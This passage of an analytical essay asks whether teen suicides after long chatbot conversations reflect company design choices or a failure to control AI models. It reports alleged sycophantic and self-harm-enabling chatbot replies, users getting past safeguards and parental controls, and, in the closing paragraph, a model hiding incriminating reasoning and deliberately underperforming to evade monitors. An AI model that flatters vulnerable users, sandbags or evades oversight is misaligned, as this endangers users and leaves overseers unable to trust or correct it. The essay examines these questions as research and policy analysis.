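Another version of the charge is that campaigners use child safety to advance a different agenda. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged that some AI safety groups were serving themselves or billionaire backers. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that the groups called this an attempt to intimidate them. Neither allegation concerned the use of the two deaths, and OpenAI was by then defending itself against the Raines' lawsuit.

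Leicht uses the word "vehicle" in *the flood*, but to criticise a political strategy. He writes that a coalition including child safety groups and labour unions is well suited to delaying the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI. But most of these allies would never accept a deal that gave up state AI laws (federal preemption) in return for a narrow federal law on AI safety. Leicht thinks the alliance has already damaged the Trahan-Obernolte bill's prospects in Congress, because policymakers trusted the safety advocates who opposed it.

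Leicht complains that campaigners have been unwilling to trade away state law for a federal measure against catastrophic risk. Garcia asked senators to preserve state product liability law. This partly answers the charge of exploitation, because we would expect campaigners to accept the trade if they cared about children only as a way to draw attention to extinction risk. But they may simply think the deal is a bad one.

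The campaigners have also been fairly open about their larger purpose, since Miller and ControlAI both move from suicide to extinction within a few paragraphs. Some organisations known for warning about extinction now work on the psychological harm itself. The Future of Life Institute was a partner in an October 2026 conference at which more than 75 academics were due to discuss that harm, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). Dalia Hashad, one of the institute's officers, told the conference that "we are in a public health emergency".

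The parents' campaigning is the best reply to the idea that nobody should make a public argument out of these deaths. Both families went to court and to the Senate because they wanted other people to draw conclusions from what had happened. In The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026), Garcia's lawyer, Meetali Jain, also argues publicly from the deaths. She estimates that about 250 people have contacted her organisation about harm from chatbots since May 2024, and she recalls Garcia telling her that Character.AI was hosting chatbots that imitated Garcia's dead son. Jain found several and spoke to one, whose voice she described as "eerily similar" to his.

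The families published their sons' stories to support particular demands, such as age checks and crisis protocols, but that does not mean they endorse every demand others add. A campaigner who cites Setzer while arguing for a halt to AI development can truthfully say that his mother wants companies held responsible, but not that she shares the fear of extinction, which she did not mention to the Senate.

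### The charge of hype

Some critics of the AI industry object that treating a suicide as proof of what AI can do makes the technology look better than it is. *Are We Supposed to Celebrate Lethal Technology?* (Muldowney and Bender, 2025) responds to Stephen Marche, who had reviewed *The AI Con* by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. Marche took a Belgian man's suicide after six weeks of talking to a chatbot as evidence of "an extraordinary new power". Hanna replied that by this standard student loans are an incredible innovation. Muldowney and Bender also criticised OpenAI for writing as if the world had to adapt to ChatGPT, when the company had designed the product and was fully responsible for it.

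Their targets were a reviewer and a company, not Soares, Sherman or Miller. The objection does apply to one passage in ControlAI's newsletter. After describing how attached some users had become to GPT-4o, Bilge and Miotti write that it takes little imagination to see how a superintelligent AI could manipulate people at scale. Soares and Yudkowsky make a similar remark about delusions in people with no history of mental illness, but call it only "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI might manipulate healthy people. Even that is generous, because a lonely or desperate person can become attached to a fairly simple program, as users of the chatbot ELIZA did in the 1960s. Attachment is as much evidence of the person's needs as of the machine's abilities.

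The objection has less force against the rest of their argument, which treats the replies as failures. Saying that a company cannot make its chatbot behave as intended does not praise the chatbot. Both camps agree that OpenAI should not have sold the product in that state, but they disagree about what kind of failure it was. Muldowney and Bender see a harmful product and a company avoiding responsibility for it, while Soares and Yudkowsky see a system that its makers do not know how to control.

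## Whether the deaths show a failure of control or a choice by the companies

In their original *Complaint* (2025), Adam Raine's parents blamed OpenAI for his death, calling it "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", and said that ChatGPT had worked exactly as designed. If they are right, OpenAI got roughly the behaviour it designed ChatGPT to produce, so the case is poor evidence that AI companies cannot control their models.

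### The Raines' case and OpenAI's defence

The Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent on it by flattering them, writing as though it had human feelings and continually inviting another message. The model also remembered personal details between conversations, a feature that OpenAI switched on by default. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they also allege that OpenAI moved the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and cut months of planned safety testing to a week. Sam Altman allegedly overruled staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm.

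The Raines' most detailed allegation concerns OpenAI's written rules for ChatGPT. Under the 2022 rules, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse requests involving content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm, with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024 OpenAI replaced those rules with the Model Spec, under which ChatGPT was supposed to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care. The Raines say their son's use rose from under an hour a day in December to nearly four hours by March, though a worsening crisis could also explain the increase.

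They describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording they quote is narrower. It is also unclear whether flat refusals were safer. Ateev Mehrotra, who worked on the RAND study of chatbots' answers about suicide, complained to Fortune that chatbots mostly "put it right back on the person" by naming a hotline.

Even the looser rules prohibited ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If it wrote what the Raines allege, it broke OpenAI's rules, which supports Soares's reading more than the Raines'. The Raines answer that the rules contradicted each other. ChatGPT had to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but it also had to assume good intentions and was not allowed to ask users what they meant.

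The Raines also say that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages in their son's conversations for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that OpenAI never stopped a conversation. The same software scored the last photograph he sent at 0 per cent risk.

In November 2025 OpenAI told the court that a full reading of the chats shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reported that the company also argued Raine had broken its terms of use and repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of blaming everyone else, including Raine. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, according to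 PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, so outsiders cannot check either side's account against them.

OpenAI's defence partly supports Soares's argument, because if a 16-year-old could talk his way past the safeguards, they were weak. But if he did so by disguising what he meant, ChatGPT may have misread him, and Soares's argument depends on it having known better. According to The Decoder, one OpenAI developer described GPT-4o as insufficiently aligned, a view closer to Soares's than to either side's in court.

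### Commercial incentives

The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticises technology designed to capture attention, attributes both deaths to the "same twisted incentive" to keep users engaged (podcast episode *How OpenAI's ChatGPT Guided a Teen to His Death*, 2025). Its policy director, Camille Carlton, said in Tech Justice Law Project's press release that Raine's death was "the inevitable outcome" of an industry that puts market dominance first. The centre's *Litigation Case Study* argues that the problem is industry-wide, because it appears in both ChatGPT, a general-purpose product, and Character.AI, which sells entertainment. The centre hopes that lawsuits will force companies to change.

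OpenAI's conduct after the death gives this account some support. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought GPT-4o back after a user backlash, although it had known since at least April that the model could become badly sycophantic. It also acknowledged that users can be less satisfied with a less sycophantic model. In October, Altman announced a version that would behave more like "what people liked about 4o", but denied that the aim was to maximise use.

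An incentive to keep people talking does not explain why a chatbot would help a user die, an outcome no company wants. Miller, of PauseAI UK, replies that negligence cannot be the whole explanation, because companies now have every reason to stop such harm, yet it continues. His argument is weaker when applied to the two deaths, because most of the pressure on companies that he describes came after them.

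### What OpenAI could have prevented

OpenAI could have prevented several of the alleged failures without any scientific advance, by testing GPT-4o for longer, switching off its memory for teenagers or sending the most alarming messages to a human reviewer. It already had staff reviewing conversations in which users planned to hurt other people. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Privacy is a defensible reason for not calling the police, but it doesn't justify letting the conversation continue. Character.AI also needed no scientific advance to add a way to alert an adult, which Megan Garcia complained it lacked.

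Acting on every warning would have drawbacks, because a detector for something rare will also flag many people who are in no danger. But a reviewer who read only the 23 messages flagged with the highest confidence would have found Raine.

Other failures are harder to attribute to a decision. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the rules. Nobody at OpenAI chose that behaviour. The score of 0 per cent for Raine's last photograph is a similar failure, and a policy of acting on every flag would not have caught the photograph.

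The Raines call the explanation about long conversations "a distraction" from the rule change, and say that ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. Yet they also rely on that explanation, citing OpenAI test results in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on single questions seeking instructions for self-harm but 73.5 per cent in conversations with several turns. The gap probably exaggerates the effect of length, because OpenAI builds its harder tests from cases that its models have handled badly.

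Selling a product with a known weakness is also a choice, so the Raines could win their defective-design claim without proving that OpenAI wanted those replies, even if Soares is right about how the model works. The two explanations differ more in what they imply for the future. If haste and commercial pressure caused most of the harm, companies that face lawsuits and take more care should be able to prevent most of it, but the failures should persist if the models are unreliable in a way that careful work cannot correct.

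### The record of fixes

The first large improvement came in August 2025 with GPT-5, which gave less than half as many sycophantic replies on OpenAI's own test. OpenAI had trained the model not to agree too readily, using examples that would normally lead it to do so.

On 3 October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 with help from more than 170 clinicians, and it published the results in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader found that 91 per cent of the new version's replies complied with OpenAI's rules, compared with 77 per cent for the August version. Clinicians who reviewed 630 replies found 52 per cent fewer undesirable answers from the new version than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time across the mental health tests, so there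 is no exact standard for a good reply. OpenAI also reported more than 95 per cent reliability in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong.

The next version lost some of these gains. The table gives the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules, according to the GPT-5.1 system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model. The scores are for the faster "Instant" versions and come from deliberately difficult conversations, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

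| Subject of the conversation | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5, October 2025 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to self-harm | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Instructions for self-harm | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

GPT-5.1 lost less than a tenth of the improvement on psychosis and mania. The first row is more awkward for OpenAI. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the October update raised the score for self-harm intent from 87.4 to 93.3 per cent, but the later card shows no change between the same two versions. The size of an improvement therefore depends a good deal on the test.

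OpenAI was still working on long conversations in May 2026. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), it reported a 50 per cent improvement in safe responses when a risk of suicide or self-harm became clear only gradually. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so the improvement could be a rise from 20 to 30 per cent or from 60 to 90. The new test must have exposed failures that the October one missed, because a score above 95 per cent cannot rise by half. OpenAI also introduced short "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones.

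The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports further gains in conversations where no single message reveals the danger. Astra also did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six of OpenAI's tests for users under 18, one of which covers self-harm.

Anthropic's results are good but uneven. In *Protecting well-being of users*, the company reported in December 2025 that its Claude models responded appropriately to between 98.6 and 99.3 per cent of single messages showing a clear risk. But the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, describes "some regressions" in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely fixed these by changing the standing instructions that the model receives on its website, a method Soares had mocked as asking nicely.

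Outside tests are scarcer. The RAND researchers asked single questions in 2025 and did not try longer conversations, where OpenAI says its safeguards weaken. The company Mpathic tested longer exchanges with 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 licensed clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest for safety and helpfulness combined, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies. The models generally handled explicit talk of suicide better than subtle signs, and all did worse in a separate test on eating disorders. Even these role plays were much shorter than Raine's use of ChatGPT, which his parents say exceeded 300 messages on some days.

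These results concern how a model behaves. Companies can also reduce harm by keeping people away from a model, as Character.AI did when it barred under-18s from open-ended chat. OpenAI now sends some sensitive conversations to safer models and offers parental controls, though the Raines point out that a *Washington Post* reporter got past the controls within minutes. Such measures may protect more teenagers than retraining does. They show that a company controls its product, but Soares's argument is about controlling what the model writes.

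### From chatbots to superintelligence

Soares and Yudkowsky predicted improvements of this kind before most of them happened, so they did not invent the idea of a patch afterwards. But if they would call any successful fix a patch, no improvement in chatbots could count against their argument.

Checking how widely a fix works and whether it lasts would test their claim. If training only hides symptoms, a fix should work mainly in the situations that developers trained on, and old problems should return or strange new ones appear in later models. If developers are learning to shape what a model is disposed to do, fixes should also work in situations they did not train on and persist in later models.

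There is evidence for both. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 to give better relationship advice and found it half as sycophantic as Opus 4.6 on that subject. The model also became less sycophantic on other subjects, which a patch limited to relationship advice would not explain. But GPT-5.1 and Fable 5 both regressed on problems that their makers had been working on. The regressions were modest, and Anthropic quickly corrected most of its own, so the record so far looks more like ordinary engineering with setbacks than a series of unrelated failures.

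Soares and Yudkowsky also expect AI systems to fail in ways a human would not. They think some developers are relying on the hope that AI will turn out humanlike by default, and they cite the strangeness of chatbot-fed delusions as evidence against that hope. The replies that the Raines attribute to ChatGPT are terrible but not especially strange. A flattering friend who wants to be someone's only confidant is a familiar human type, and ChatGPT learned from human writing.

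They could reply that success with chatbots is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, because a much more capable system would face situations that no test had covered. This may be true, but if chatbots are too different from superintelligence for the improvements to be reassuring, a chatbot's reply to a teenager can't be strong evidence that superintelligence would cause extinction either. A single failure does disprove the claim that present methods guarantee good behaviour, which no number of passed tests could prove. This is a reason not to rely on a guarantee, but it does not show that disaster is likely.

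A rare failure matters more if nobody can correct it. Suppose a chatbot gave a dangerous reply to one in every thousand users who discussed suicide with it. With 1.2 million such users a week, 1,200 people would get a dangerous reply each week, which is a public health problem. But the company could read the conversations, retrain the model or withdraw it. Now suppose a system that nobody could switch off or retrain made 1,000 decisions, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The probability of avoiding catastrophe in all of them is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent.

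The calculation shows why a low failure rate does not reassure Soares and Yudkowsky, but real failures would not be independent. Depending on whether its goals were safe or dangerous, a system might never cause a catastrophe or might cause one as soon as it could. Nobody can therefore use a chatbot's failure rate to calculate the risk from a superintelligence.

Altman gave the opposing view in a public talk on 11 April 2025, the day Raine died. He said that companies learn to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". The fixes made since then suggest that this works for chatbots, though some of the harm fell on users who had not agreed to bear it. If Altman is right, the lessons will keep applying as models improve. Soares and Yudkowsky predict that they will stop applying once an AI can recognise a test and behave well until its developers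 trust it.

The most relevant evidence on that disagreement comes from OpenAI's comparison of two models and does not concern suicide. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also warns that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.
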